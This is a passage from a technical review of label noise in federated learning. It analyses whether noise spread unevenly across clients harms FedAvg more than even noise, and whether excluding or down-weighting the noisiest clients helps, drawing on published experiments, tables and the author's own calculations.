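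It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to wrong labels, because the two kinds of noise affect the gradient differently. Training on a blurred image of a dog labeled "dog" still raises the model's score for dog, though from poorer features, while training on a sharp one labeled "wolf" lowers it. Wrong labels would also change the centralized baseline. Blur did little harm to training on a single machine, but the networks that Liu and colleagues and Maini and colleagues trained without federation memorized wrong labels. The gap between federated and centralized training could therefore be narrower for wrong labels than for corrupted inputs, because centralized training would also suffer more from them.

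## Is uneven noise worse than the same amount spread evenly?

Tam and colleagues concluded that label noise does more harm when it varies more between clients, and Liang and colleagues concluded the same for non-IID data. But both experiments changed other things along with the variation, and in the simplest federated setting the variation has no effect.

### When the division of noise makes no difference

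Suppose that the data are IID, that all clients train in every round, and that each takes a single gradient step on all its data. Write $g_k(w_t)$ for the average gradient over client $k$'s $n_k$ examples, $n$ for the total number of examples and $\eta$ for the learning rate. The weighted average that Peng and colleagues use for full participation then becomes

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\bigl(w_t - \eta\, g_k(w_t)\bigr) = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k(w_t)$$

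The last sum is the average gradient over all $n$ examples, so the server takes exactly the step that a single machine would take on the pooled data. It does not matter which client supplied which label. With IID data, the pooled labels follow the average transition matrix:

$$\bar T = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, T_k$$

If five of ten equal clients are clean and the other five have 80% symmetric noise, $\bar T$ has 0.6 on its diagonal and 0.044 everywhere else. $\bar T$ is the same if all ten have 40% symmetric noise. Apart from random variation, FedAvg learns the same model in both cases.

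A fair comparison has to hold the whole average matrix fixed, not only the average rate. Suppose there are ten classes and nine clients, each with pair-flip noise at 40%. If each client mislabels a given class as a different one of the other nine, the average matrix is that of symmetric noise, and the true class leads the most common wrong class by 0.56. If all nine clients make the same confusions, the average rate is still 40% but the lead is only 0.20 (own calculation), so in this example the noise is milder when the clients' errors differ.

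Several departures from this setting break the equality:

- Clients take more than one local step. From the second step on, each client computes its gradient at parameters that its own wrong labels have already shifted, so the gradients no longer add up to the pooled one.
- Only some clients train in each round, so the share of wrong labels changes from round to round.
- Clients hold different classes. The noise rate within a class then depends on which clients hold it.
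- The server's weights don't match the amounts of data. Tam and colleagues, for example, write FedAvg as a plain average over clients. If one client has 900 clean examples and another has 100 with 80% noise, 8% of the pooled labels are wrong, but a plain average gives wrong labels the influence they would have at 40% (own calculation).
- Clients rescale their gradients, for instance by clipping long ones or by using the Adam optimizer. Clipping shortens the gradients of noisy clients most, since those stay long late in training.

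Even on one machine, the order of clean and noisy data can matter. *Learning from Data with Heterogeneous Noise using SGD* (2014) finds that whether stochastic gradient descent should use a clean or a noisy dataset first depends on the learning rate.

None of these departures necessarily makes uneven noise worse. In a two-class problem where all images of a class look alike, the model only has to learn one number, the log-odds of the labeled classes. If each client trains until it fits its own labels, a client with 10% noise ends at log-odds of 2.20 and one with 70% noise at −0.85. The server averages them to 0.67, which gives the true class a probability of 66%. If both clients had 40% noise, the probability would be 60% (own calculation). With long local training, uneven noise is therefore less harmful than even noise in this example, but it becomes more harmful once the average rate exceeds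 50%. Real networks also memorize individual labels, which the example leaves out, so experiments have to determine which kind of noise is worse in practice.

### A bound that depends only on the total

The best-known theoretical result on the question also ignores how the noise is divided. Ke, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Quantifying the Impact of Label Noise on Federated Learning*, compare two losses of the same shared model $W$: its expected loss $L(W)$ on the clients' noisy labels and its expected loss $L^\dagger(W)$ on the true ones. Their Theorem 3 bounds the gap between the two for cross-entropy loss:

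$$\bigl|L^\dagger(W) - L(W)\bigr| \le \Omega \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, D_k, \qquad D_k = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{c} \bigl|q_k(c \mid x) - p(c \mid x)\bigr|$$

Here $p(c \mid x)$ is the true probability of class $c$ for an image $x$, and $q_k(c \mid x)$ is the probability that client $k$ labels the image as $c$. $D_k$ measures how far apart the two are on average, and $\Omega$ is an upper limit on the size of the model's class scores. The theorem assumes that images have the same distribution at all clients but places no condition on the training algorithm.

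If each image has one true class, a wrong label counts twice in $D_k$, once as probability missing from the true class and once as probability added to another. The right-hand side is then $2\,\Omega \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\varepsilon_k$, where the sum is the data-weighted average noise rate (own calculation). In an example from Ke and colleagues, one of two equally sized clients mislabels 3 of 25 points and the other mislabels none. The weighted sum of the $D_k$ is 3/25, double the pooled noise rate of 3/50.

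The bound is therefore the same for ten clients with 40% label noise as for five clean clients and five with 80%. An intermediate step in the proof, before absolute values are taken, gives a stronger result. At that step, the gap depends on the clients only through the weighted average of their label probabilities, so for any fixed model, uneven noise and even noise with the same average noise matrix produce exactly the same gap.

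But the theorem applies to a fixed model, and in practice it matters which model FedAvg arrives at. Two divisions of the noise could lead training to different parameters without contradicting the theorem. The gap is also a poor guide to accuracy. A model that gives every class the same score has a gap of zero under any amount of noise, although it can only guess (own calculation).

The bound can also be very loose, as Ke and colleagues acknowledge. For networks with the common ReLU activation, they replace $\Omega$ with a quantity that grows at most like $t^{L+1}E^{(L+1)/2}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds, $E$ the length of local training and $L$ the number of layers. With three layers, the bound can grow ten-thousandfold when the number of rounds grows tenfold. The bound doesn't justify the claim in the conference version of their work, *On the Impact of Label Noise in Federated Learning*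 (2023), that averaging local parameters always leads to a linear relation between noise and performance. The relation between noise and accuracy can be curved even if the loss gap has a linear upper limit, and the proof doesn't use averaging.

Their experiment is more informative about uneven noise. They split MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, equally between two clients and trained with FedAvg. They tested all 100 combinations of the two clients' symmetric noise rates, from 0% to 90% in steps of ten. A straight line relating the shared model's accuracy to the total proportion of wrong labels accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.98$). If accuracy depends only on that total, noise rates of 0% and 80% should give about the same accuracy as 40% on each client.

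An $R^2$ of 0.98 is still compatible with a modest effect of unevenness. If accuracy falls from 98% to 10% over the grid, the typical distance from the line is about 3 points (own calculation), so a penalty of several points for the most uneven pairs could go unnoticed. Comparing pairs with the same sum would test this directly, but Ke and colleagues did not report that comparison. In their larger experiments with 4 and 15 clients, every client had the same noise rate. MNIST is also an easy task, and two clients that train in every round are a favorable case for averaging.

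### The same average rate, with and without a spread

Liang and colleagues made the most direct comparison, between 40% noise at every client and a separate rate for each client drawn from 30% to 50%. They trained VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and full participation. The table gives the test accuracy in percent, averaged over the last ten rounds and three runs.

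| Noise | Rate | IID | Three classes per client | Dirichlet class skew (0.1) | Unequal amounts of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.8 ± 0.2 | 73.1 ± 4.3 | 78.7 ± 3.6 | 91.3 ± 0.4 |
| Symmetric | 40% everywhere | 65.1 ± 0.4 | 33.0 ± 1.9 | 30.4 ± 6.3 | 64.3 ± 3.1 |
| Symmetric | 30% to 50% | 65.5 ± 0.8 | 17.3 ± 1.8 | 26.1 ± 8.7 | 62.9 ± 4.8 |
| Pair-flip | 40% everywhere | 57.9 ± 0.6 | 44.1 ± 3.7 | 42.0 ± 5.5 | 57.1 ± 0.8 |
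| Pair-flip | 30% to 50% | 58.4 ± 1.5 | 26.5 ± 2.9 | 39.5 ± 6.7 | 54.8 ± 3.1 |

Liang and colleagues concluded from these results that client-specific noise is harder whenever the data are not IID. They suggested that simple weighted averaging cannot combine what clients with different noise patterns have learned. The results support the first claim only for the split with three classes per client, where accuracy fell by 16 points under symmetric noise and 18 under pair-flip noise, far more than the variation between runs. With Dirichlet skew, the drops of 4.3 and 2.5 points are smaller than that variation.

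The drops with unequal amounts of data are also small enough to be due to chance. In this partition a few clients hold most of the data, so the overall share of wrong labels depends heavily on the rates those clients draw. In a single run, that share would typically differ from the 40% target by 4.3 points. In the IID experiments, each additional point of symmetric noise near 40% lowered accuracy by about one point, so the average accuracy of three runs would vary by about 2.5 points, more than the observed drop of 1.4. For pair-flip noise, the expected variation is 3.2 points and the observed drop is 2.3 (own calculation).

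On IID data, uneven rates did no measurable harm. For symmetric noise with average rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, accuracy was always higher with uneven rates than with even ones, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. For pair-flip noise, it ranged from 0.9 points lower to 1.0 points higher. The uneven runs lasted 700 rounds and the even runs 500, so the small advantage may come from the longer training. Either way, using five local epochs per round did not noticeably break the equivalence with training on pooled data.

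This result covers only a narrow spread of noise rates. Liang and colleagues kept the spread narrow because, with ten random draws from a wider range, the overall noise rate can stray from its target. They could have avoided this by setting the rates directly, for example at 0% for five clients and 80% for the other five, which would have raised the standard deviation from 6 points to 40. If the harm from unevenness is proportional to the variance of the rates, it would then be 48 times as large, so a penalty of 0.3 points, too small to see in these experiments, would become 14 points (own calculation).

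### Why the three-class result is hard to interpret

The two arms of the comparison differ in more than how noise rates vary across clients. The arm with uneven rates also uses Liang's localized noise, which flips labels only among the classes a client holds. This restriction has no effect in the IID partition, where every client holds all classes, but it affects every wrong label when each client holds only three.

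Restricting wrong labels to the classes a client has makes class skew in the labels more severe. Without the restriction, 31% of a client's labels are for classes it doesn't have (own calculation). These labels are wrong, but they keep the local model from learning that seven of the ten classes never occur. With the restriction, only three classes appear in the client's labels. Averaging then combines ten models that have each learned to ignore most classes.

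The restriction can also help under pair-flip noise, because it forces clients to mislabel the same class as different classes. Each class has three holders on average. If each holder mislabels it as a different class, the true label's share in the pooled data exceeds that of the most common wrong label by 0.47, compared with 0.20 when all clients share one noise matrix (own calculation). Under symmetric noise, the restriction changes the pooled data little.

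Results from other datasets suggest that both effects are real. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in points, when noise rates vary across clients instead of being the same for all. In the column for limited classes, each client holds 3 of 10 classes, or 50 of 100 for CIFAR-100. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Noise | IID | Limited classes | Dirichlet class skew | Unequal amounts |
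|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Symmetric | +0.4 | −15.8 | −4.3 | −1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pair-flip | +0.6 | −17.6 | −2.5 | −2.3 |
| MNIST | Symmetric | −0.5 | +2.8 | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| MNIST | Pair-flip | −0.6 | +6.8 | +7.3 | −2.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Symmetric | +0.7 | −1.7 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pair-flip | +0.5 | +6.5 | +3.8 | −1.3 |
| SVHN | Symmetric | −1.3 | −8.7 | −11.4 | −0.6 |
| SVHN | Pair-flip | −2.0 | −16.7 | −1.8 | −0.6 |

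On MNIST and CIFAR-100 with skewed classes, accuracy was 4 to 7 points higher under client-specific pair-flip noise than under shared noise. The restriction should help most when pair-flip noise is combined with skewed classes. These are also the datasets where holding only some of the classes did little harm without noise, lowering accuracy by less than 1 point on MNIST and 3 on CIFAR-100, compared with 18 on CIFAR-10. The explanation fits these results, but Liang and colleagues did not test it.

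The large drops on SVHN under symmetric noise are weak evidence about the effect of uneven noise, because both runs in each comparison failed. With one noise rate for all clients, accuracy was 19.59% in both class-skewed partitions, which is exactly the share of test images labeled 1 (5,099 of 26,032). The model had apparently learned to predict 1 for every image.

A third condition, in which every client has 40% noise and labels flip only among the classes that client holds, would separate the causes. *FedRG* compares the same two conditions as Liang and colleagues, so it has the same problem. Peng's benchmark avoids the problem by letting labels flip to any class at every client, but it cannot show the effect of uneven rates because all its clients have the same rate.

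### A wider bell curve also contains more noise

Tam and colleagues varied the spread of noise across 20 clients, comparing their truncated bell curves of widths 0.40 and 0.45, both centered on 0.3. The noise was symmetric, and training ran for 150 rounds of ten local epochs. They observed that the harm from noisy clients increases with the width of the curve.

However, truncation gives the wider curve a higher average noise rate, and the actual spread is nearly the same for both curves. A third setting, with center 0.4 and width 0.45, gives an idea of how much the extra noise matters. The accuracies are for FedAvg with IID data split equally among clients.

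| | Center 0.3, width 0.40 | Center 0.3, width 0.45 | Center 0.4, width 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average noise rate (own calculation) | 41.7% | 43.1% | 46.5% |
| Spread between clients (own calculation) | 25.3 points | 26.1 points | 26.4 points |
| MNIST | 89.1% | 88.8% | 86.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 79.3% | 78.3% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.0% | 55.0% | 51.2% |

Going from the second setting to the third adds 3.4 points of noise while the spread barely changes. If accuracy falls in proportion to the noise, the 1.4 extra points in the second setting should lower accuracy by 0.9 points on MNIST, 1.3 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10 (own calculation). Accuracy fell by 0.3, 1.0 and 2.0 points relative to the first setting. The higher average noise rate is enough to explain these losses. When clients had different amounts of data, accuracy was again slightly lower with the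 wider curve, by 0.6, 0.4 and 1.7 points.

Chance could also have produced differences of this size. With only 20 draws from such a wide distribution, the average noise rate typically differs from its expected value by almost 6 points (own calculation). That error is several times the difference between the two settings, so it could explain the difference unless both used the same underlying random numbers.

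Much more uneven noise may have a different effect. When Tam and colleagues gave each client a 0.4 probability of having all its data mislabeled, FedAvg reached only 42.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although the expected noise rate was slightly lower than in the bell-curve settings.

### Uneven noise leaves more to learn from

An argument from information theory favors uneven noise. With $C$ equally common classes, a label with symmetric noise at rate $\varepsilon$ carries this many bits about the true class:

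$$I(\varepsilon) = \log_2 C - H(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \log_2 (C-1), \qquad H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

With ten classes, a clean label carries 3.32 bits of information, a label with 40% noise carries 1.08, and one with 80% noise carries only 0.06. Raising the noise from 0 to 40% destroys much more information than raising it from 40% to 80%, so concentrating the wrong labels at a few clients preserves more information than spreading them evenly. The following values assume an average noise rate of 40% and equally large clients (own calculation).

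| Clients' noise rates | Bits per label if the rates are known | Bits per label if they are unknown |
|---|---|---|
| All 40% | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Spread evenly from 30% to 50% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| Half 10%, half 70% | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| Half 0%, half 80% | 1.69 | 1.08 |

The last row has 56% more information than the first, and nearly all of the last row's information comes from the clean half. A server that knew which clients were clean could discard the others and lose only 2% of the information. For any average rate, uneven noise leaves at least as much information as even noise, because the curve $I(\varepsilon)$ bends upward everywhere. But FedAvg doesn't take advantage of this, because it weights clients by the number of examples they hold. The second row shows that Liang's spread was too narrow for even a perfect method to gain much.

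The calculation treats each label on its own, while a network also learns from the images and from the agreement between many labels. Theory on learning from several sources takes that into account. Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2005), in *Learning from Data of Variable Quality*, studied a learner that has several piles of two-class data and knows each pile's noise rate. If a classifier's true error rate is $e$, its expected error on a pile with noise rate $\eta_i$ is

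$$e + \eta_i\,(1 - 2e)$$

As long as $\eta_i$ is below one half, a better classifier still has a lower expected error on the noisy labels. The noise multiplies the differences in expected error between classifiers by $1 - 2\eta_i$, which makes them harder to distinguish from chance variation. Adding a noisy dataset therefore helps by reducing chance variation but hurts by raising the average noise rate.

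Crammer and colleagues resolve this trade-off by sorting the piles from cleanest to noisiest. For each cutoff, they calculate an upper bound on the error of a classifier trained on all the piles up to it, and they choose the cutoff with the lowest bound. They also study a simpler problem, estimating how often a coin lands heads from the tosses of other, slightly different coins, and prove that in this case it is best to use all of a pile or none of it.

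One simulation used up to 12 piles of training data with noise rates from 0.1% to 50%, and the noisiest piles were also the largest. The method correctly picked the eighth pile as the cutoff, and the classifier had an error rate of 1.8%. The first eight piles held only 24% of the examples, but just 5% of their labels were wrong, compared with 32% of the labels overall (own calculation). If the same number of wrong labels had been spread evenly, every pile would have had 32% noise, and selecting piles could not have lowered that rate. The error bounds were much higher than the actual errors, but their curve had a similar shape, which is enough for choosing a cutoff.

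Weighting sources by their quality uses the data more flexibly than a cutoff. Scott and Zhang (2019), in *Learning from Multiple Corrupted Sources, with Application to Learning from Label Proportions*, analyze a method that first corrects the loss at each source for its known noise rate, so that the expected loss equals the loss on clean labels. With $n$ examples per source, two classes and symmetric noise at rates $\rho_i$, their error bound is proportional to

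$$\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2 c_i^2}, \qquad c_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}\,(1 - 2\rho_i)}$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to one. The best weights are proportional to $1/c_i^2$, so sources close to 50% noise count for almost nothing. In an example that Scott and Zhang give, nine sources have 1% noise and a tenth has 49%. The average is 5.8%. Compared with a bound for ten sources that all have 5.8% noise, the bound for the uneven sources is 14 times as high with equal weights and 5% lower with the best weights (own calculation).

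The same pattern holds for all noise rates below 50%. Compared with even noise of the same average, uneven noise never gives a higher bound with the best weights and never gives a lower one with equal weights (own calculation). With equal weights, the harm comes from the correction, which divides by $1 - 2\rho_i$ and so multiplies the loss differences of the nearly random source by 50. Plain FedAvg doesn't correct the loss, so the factor of 14 doesn't apply to it. Uneven noise could harm a federated method more than it harms FedAvg if the method estimates each client's noise and corrects for it but still weights clients by size.

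Learning from several sources can take more data even when the noise level is constant. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, consider a learner that must output a good classifier for each of $k$ sources. For a single source with bounded label noise, the number of examples needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best error can grow as slowly as $1/\epsilon$. For $k$ sources it grows as $k/\epsilon^2$ unless the learner treats each source separately, so halving $\epsilon$ takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. Hanashiro and colleagues find that the extra data is needed to certify that a classifier is close to the best one for every source. FedAvg trains one model for all clients without certifying this, so the result gives no reason to expect that IID clients with uneven noise will do worse than clients that all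 have the average rate.

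## Do the noisiest clients cause most of the damage?

The noisiest clients could cause most of the damage either because they hold most of the wrong labels or because each of their wrong labels does more harm than one at a cleaner client. The difference matters when a project has a limited budget for checking labels. If all wrong labels are equally harmful, correcting a thousand of them helps as much at a fairly clean client as at the noisiest one.

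### How many of the wrong labels they hold

The share of wrong labels held by the noisiest clients depends on how experimenters assign noise rates. The table is our own calculation and assumes that all clients are the same size.

| Clients' noise rates | Wrong labels at the noisiest quarter | Wrong labels at the noisiest half |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform range, 30% to 50% | 30% | 56% |
| Linear ramp, 0 to 80% | 44% | 75% |
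| Truncated Gaussian, center 0.3, width 0.4 | 46% | 75% |
| Half of clients noisy, nominal levels 30% to 100% | 63% | 100% |
| 20% of clients wholly mislabeled, the rest clean | 100% | 100% |

In the linear ramp, the noisiest quarter of clients have noise rates between 60% and 80% but hold less than half of the wrong labels. For these clients to cause half of the damage, each of their wrong labels would have to do 29% more harm than a wrong label from the other clients (own calculation).

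### Does a wrong label do more harm at a noisier client?

*Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (2025) attributes the loss of accuracy largely to high-noise clients, on the grounds that they bring more misinformation into the model. This reason concerns how many wrong labels those clients have, not how much harm each one does. The experiments assume the claim rather than test it. They use CIFAR-10 with class skew and noise rates that increase linearly across clients. When the highest rate goes from 40% to 80%, FedAvg's accuracy falls from 63.0% to 45.3%. But this change doubles every client's noise rate and leaves each client's share of the wrong labels the same, so it can't show which clients did the damage.

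The paper's method, MaskedOptim, sorts clients into a cleaner and a noisier group and corrects labels only in the noisier one. It beat FedAvg by about 8 points on the milder ramp and 16 on the steeper one. These gains don't show that the noisier clients cause most of the damage, because the method also adjusts for class skew and replaces the server's average with a geometric median. On CIFAR-10-N, which crowd workers labeled, the method gained only 0.5 points when the data were IID and all clients had about the same noise rate. It gained 8.0 points with the same class skew as in the ramp experiments. The whole gain on the milder ramp may therefore come from better handling of class skew. The paper's ablations switch off one part of the method at a time, and none leaves out the noisiest clients.

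Ke and colleagues found that the shared model's accuracy fell roughly linearly as the noise level rose. This is also consistent with each wrong label doing about the same harm, whichever client holds it.

Two of the settings that Xu and colleagues tested on IID CIFAR-10, both with many clients, have the same expected noise rate of 27% (own calculation), so they can be compared. In the first, 40% of the clients are noisy, with nominal noise levels between 50% and 100%. In the second, 60% are noisy, with levels between 0 and 100%. Clients above the 50% level hold all the wrong labels in the first setting and three quarters of them in the second. FedAvg's best accuracy was 88.3% in the first and 86.1% in the second, so the noise did less damage when it was concentrated in fewer clients.

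Part of that gap may be due to chance in drawing the noise rates. Xu and colleagues also ran JointOpt, a label-correcting method, on the pooled data, where only the total amount of noise matters. JointOpt also scored 0.9 points lower in the second setting, which suggests that this setting happened to contain more wrong labels. Still, these results show no sign that wrong labels do extra harm at the noisier clients.

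A simple model gives a rough estimate of where extra harm should appear. It uses the gap between the true class's score and the other scores, which shrinks as symmetric noise increases. Suppose that each client trains until its local model's gap matches that of its average label, and that averaging the models also averages their gaps. The next table shows how much nine extra points of noise at one client reduce its gap with ten classes (own calculation).

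| Client's noise rate rises | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1% to 10% | 6.79 | 4.39 | 2.40 |
| from 40% to 49% | 2.60 | 2.24 | 0.37 |
| from 70% to 79% | 1.35 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| from 90% to 99% | 0.00 | −2.40 | 2.40 |

In this model, one more wrong label does only slightly more harm at a client with 70% noise than at one with 40%. The harm becomes much larger above 90%, where the true class is the rarest label and training pushes the network away from the right answer. It is just as large at nearly clean clients, because their confident predictions contribute a lot to the average. This is only a rough guide, because real clients don't train to convergence in every round and their networks memorize individual labels.

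A direct test would compare a model trained after correcting a set number of wrong labels at the noisiest clients with one trained after correcting the same number at mildly noisy clients. Neither Xu's experiments nor the MaskedOptim paper includes this comparison.

### Clients with only wrong labels

In Tam and colleagues' all-or-nothing runs, every label at a noisy client is wrong, so these runs go beyond the 90% point. The table shows FedAvg's accuracy in percent with 20 clients and IID data. The last column gives its accuracy under graded noise drawn from their bell curve with center 0.3 and width 0.40, with an average noise rate of about 42%.

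| Dataset | Amount of data per client | 20% wholly mislabeled | 30% wholly mislabeled | 40% wholly mislabeled | Graded noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Equal | 88.0 | 94.0 | 87.6 | 89.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Equal | 75.9 | 81.3 | 67.6 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Equal | 58.2 | 51.2 | 42.8 | 57.0 |
| MNIST | Unequal | 97.1 | 83.8 | 82.8 | 90.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Unequal | 86.5 | 75.9 | 68.8 | 80.4 |
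| CIFAR-10 | Unequal | 64.7 | 55.7 | 44.9 | 58.5 |

On CIFAR-10, each additional 10% of clients whose labels were all wrong lowered accuracy by 7 to 11 points. But on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, when clients had equal amounts of data, accuracy was higher with 30% of these clients than with 20%.

More bad clients are very unlikely to have caused the rise, which doesn't appear when the amounts of data are unequal. The percentages are probabilities, so the actual number of bad clients varies. If bad clients were drawn independently for each run, the 30% run would have fewer of them than the 20% run about 18% of the time (own calculation). Tam and colleagues also note that FedAvg's accuracy was still unstable at the end of the 30% runs, which makes an average over the last ten rounds unreliable.

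These runs are the best evidence that some wrong labels do more harm than others. In all six rows, accuracy was 1 to 14 points lower with 40% of clients wholly mislabeled than with graded noise, even though the expected number of wrong labels was slightly smaller. On CIFAR-10 with equal amounts of data, wholly mislabeling 20% of clients reduced accuracy almost as much as graded noise with twice as many wrong labels.

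The evidence is still weak, because in the 40% setting the actual share of bad clients typically differs from its target by 11 points (own calculation). If all six runs used the same unlucky draw, most of the difference could be chance. If the difference is real, the simple model could explain why Xu's results look different. In Xu's scheme a replacement label can be the true one, so with ten classes the expected noise rate at a client never exceeds 90%. The labels at its worst clients are therefore uninformative, rather than systematically wrong as they are at Tam's.

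Tam and colleagues built a method that gives suspected noisy clients less weight and later replaces their labels with the shared model's confident predictions. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, they measure how much accuracy each part recovers. The figures are again percent accuracy for IID data.

| Training method | 20% wholly mislabeled | 30% wholly mislabeled | Graded, average 42% | Graded, average 46.5% |
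|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2 | 51.2 | 57.0 | 51.2 |
| Relabeling without the weight penalty | 56.6 | 51.1 | 54.4 | 47.5 |
| Weight penalty without relabeling | 76.3 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 55.3 |
| Both | 78.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 | 58.7 |

Giving noisy clients less weight recovered 18 and 14 points when their data was wholly mislabeled, but only 2 and 4 points under graded noise. Relabeling without this reweighting recovered nothing, presumably because the shared model was too inaccurate to supply good labels. Using both gained another 2 to 13 points over reweighting without relabeling. Differences of a few points mean little here, since another table lists the full method's score in the last setting as 62.9% instead of 58.7%.

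In the all-or-nothing runs, the suspected clients hold all the wrong labels, so reducing those clients' weight reduces the influence of every wrong label. Under graded noise, many wrong labels are at clients that keep their full weight. This could explain the contrast between the two kinds of noise even if every wrong label does equal harm.

### Excluding noisy clients or reducing their weight

The best weight for clients whose labels are almost all wrong appears to be zero. In *Federated Learning with Extremely Noisy Clients via Negative Distillation*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained ten clients, eight with clean labels and two with 99% noise. They varied the weight of one client while the others shared the remaining weight equally. The shared model did best when the extremely noisy client had no weight, while clean clients contributed to its accuracy. Lu and colleagues conclude that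 the server should discard extremely noisy clients' models instead of giving them a small weight.

In a larger test on CIFAR-10, 5 of 20 clients had 99% label noise. FedAvg reached 74.3% accuracy, and leaving out the clients that the server identified as extremely noisy raised this to 80.0%. This is close to an experiment that removes only the noisiest clients, but those clients had almost no correct labels, and the test didn't compare removing them with removing the same number of wrong labels from other clients.

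Excluding clients can do more harm than good at moderate noise rates. *Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels* (Morafah, Chang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ClipFL. In each round, the server tests the ten participating clients' models on 5,000 correctly labeled images and averages only the best five. After 80 rounds, it excludes the half of all clients that most often missed the top five, and the rest train for 40 more. In the main experiments, 50 of the 100 clients had symmetric noise, all at the same rate.

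The table gives the results for IID data and a network pretrained on other images. The last column shows how much information a noisy client's label carries about the true class, compared with a clean label (own calculation).

| Dataset | Noise rate at noisy clients | FedAvg | With exclusion | Change in points | Information per noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 55.6% | 69.4% | +13.8 | 22% |
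| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 42.2% | 59.1% | +17.0 | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 42.1% | 43.2% | +1.1 | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 31.7% | 41.2% | +9.5 | 9% |

On CIFAR-100 with 50% noise, excluding half the clients brought almost no benefit. With three other training algorithms instead of FedAvg, the change ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 3.6. The wrong labels in CIFAR-100 are spread over 99 classes, so the correct label is still much more common than any single wrong one. CIFAR-100 also has fewer images per class. Before exclusion, the clients together have 450 training images per class, compared with 4,500 on CIFAR-10 (own calculation).

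Morafah and colleagues also varied the noise rate on CIFAR-10, making either 30% or 80% of the clients noisy and excluding the same share. Plain FedAvg did better at noise rates below 30%, and exclusion did better from 40% upward. At noise rates of 80% and above, exclusion gained at least 11 points when 30% of clients were noisy and at least 18 when 80% were. At the break-even point, a noisy label carries between a third and 45% of the information in a clean one. The CIFAR-100 result with almost no gain falls in the same range (own calculation), but two cases are too few to establish a rule.

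These gains don't reflect exclusion alone, because the method already ignores half of the participating models during the first 80 rounds and needs correctly labeled images that FedAvg never uses. All noisy clients had the same noise rate, so the experiments also can't show whether removing only the noisiest would have been enough. When Morafah and colleagues varied how many clients they excluded, accuracy fell once the share passed 60%, because the method was then removing clean clients.

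Reducing a client's weight is less drastic. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dawid-Skene-model-based label-noise mitigation for federated learning*, gave clients noise rates from 10% to 100% in steps of ten. Their method, FedDS, has all participating clients' models classify the same unlabeled images. It estimates each model's accuracy on each class from the pattern of agreement, using a statistical model originally developed for human annotators. The server then weights clients by their average estimated accuracy, so a model that is right 10% of the time still gets a sixth of the weight of one that is right 60% of the time.

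On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 55.2% to 59.4% under symmetric noise and from 53.8% to 58.7% under asymmetric noise. The size of the gain depends on how many iterations are used for the estimate. In a separate test, accuracy ranged from 56.1% with 50 iterations to 60.5% with 500.

The kind of mistake also affected FedAvg's scores in this experiment. FedAvg did slightly worse with asymmetric noise than with symmetric noise, even though an average of only 22% of labels were wrong, compared with 55%. The asymmetric noise affects only four of the ten classes (it turns cats into dogs, for example), and within those classes the wrong label is on average more common than the right one. A network that learned the most common label for each class would get all four wrong and score at most 60% (own calculation). A client with fewer wrong labels can therefore do more damage than a noisier one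 if its mistakes agree with those of other clients.

Dong and colleagues also compared FedDS with ClipFL and with FOCUS, an older method that weights clients by their losses. ClipFL and FOCUS both had correctly labeled images at the server. FedDS came first in three of nine combinations of dataset and class distribution and second in the other six, mostly by small margins. So excluding clients has no consistent advantage over giving them less weight when noise rates vary gradually.

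### The cost of losing their images

Excluding a client discards its correct labels, along with mislabeled images that would be useful if someone could relabel them. In the linear ramp from 0 to 80%, excluding the noisiest quarter of clients lowers the average noise rate from 40% to 30% and discards an eighth of all correct labels. Excluding the noisiest half lowers the rate to 20% but discards a third of all correct labels (own calculation).

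Xu and colleagues estimate how much the noisy clients' images improve accuracy. Their method first trains on all clients while correcting some labels, then trains only on the relatively clean clients, relabels the others' data with the resulting model, and finally trains on all clients again. The table shows how much accuracy fell on IID CIFAR-10 when they left out one of the two later training stages. Noisy clients had nominal noise levels between 50% and 100%.

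| Share of noisy clients | Full method | Loss without the clean-clients stage | Loss without readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 94.2% | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 60% | 92.5% | 3.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 80% | 90.6% | 6.8 points | 1.6 points |

Temporarily excluding the noisier clients helped more than bringing them back, and both steps helped more as the share of noisy clients grew. Bringing them back may help even less than it appears to, because the final stage also adds training time.

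Lu and colleagues similarly found that the images of their extremely noisy clients were useful. Using the images again, with labels predicted by the shared model, raised accuracy from 80.0% to 81.3%. Separately, the server trained the shared model to disagree with those clients' models on 128 unlabeled images, which raised accuracy to 81.9%. This can work because the predictions of a model trained on 99% wrong labels are fairly reliably wrong. Combining the two techniques gave 82.1%, so their benefits largely overlap.

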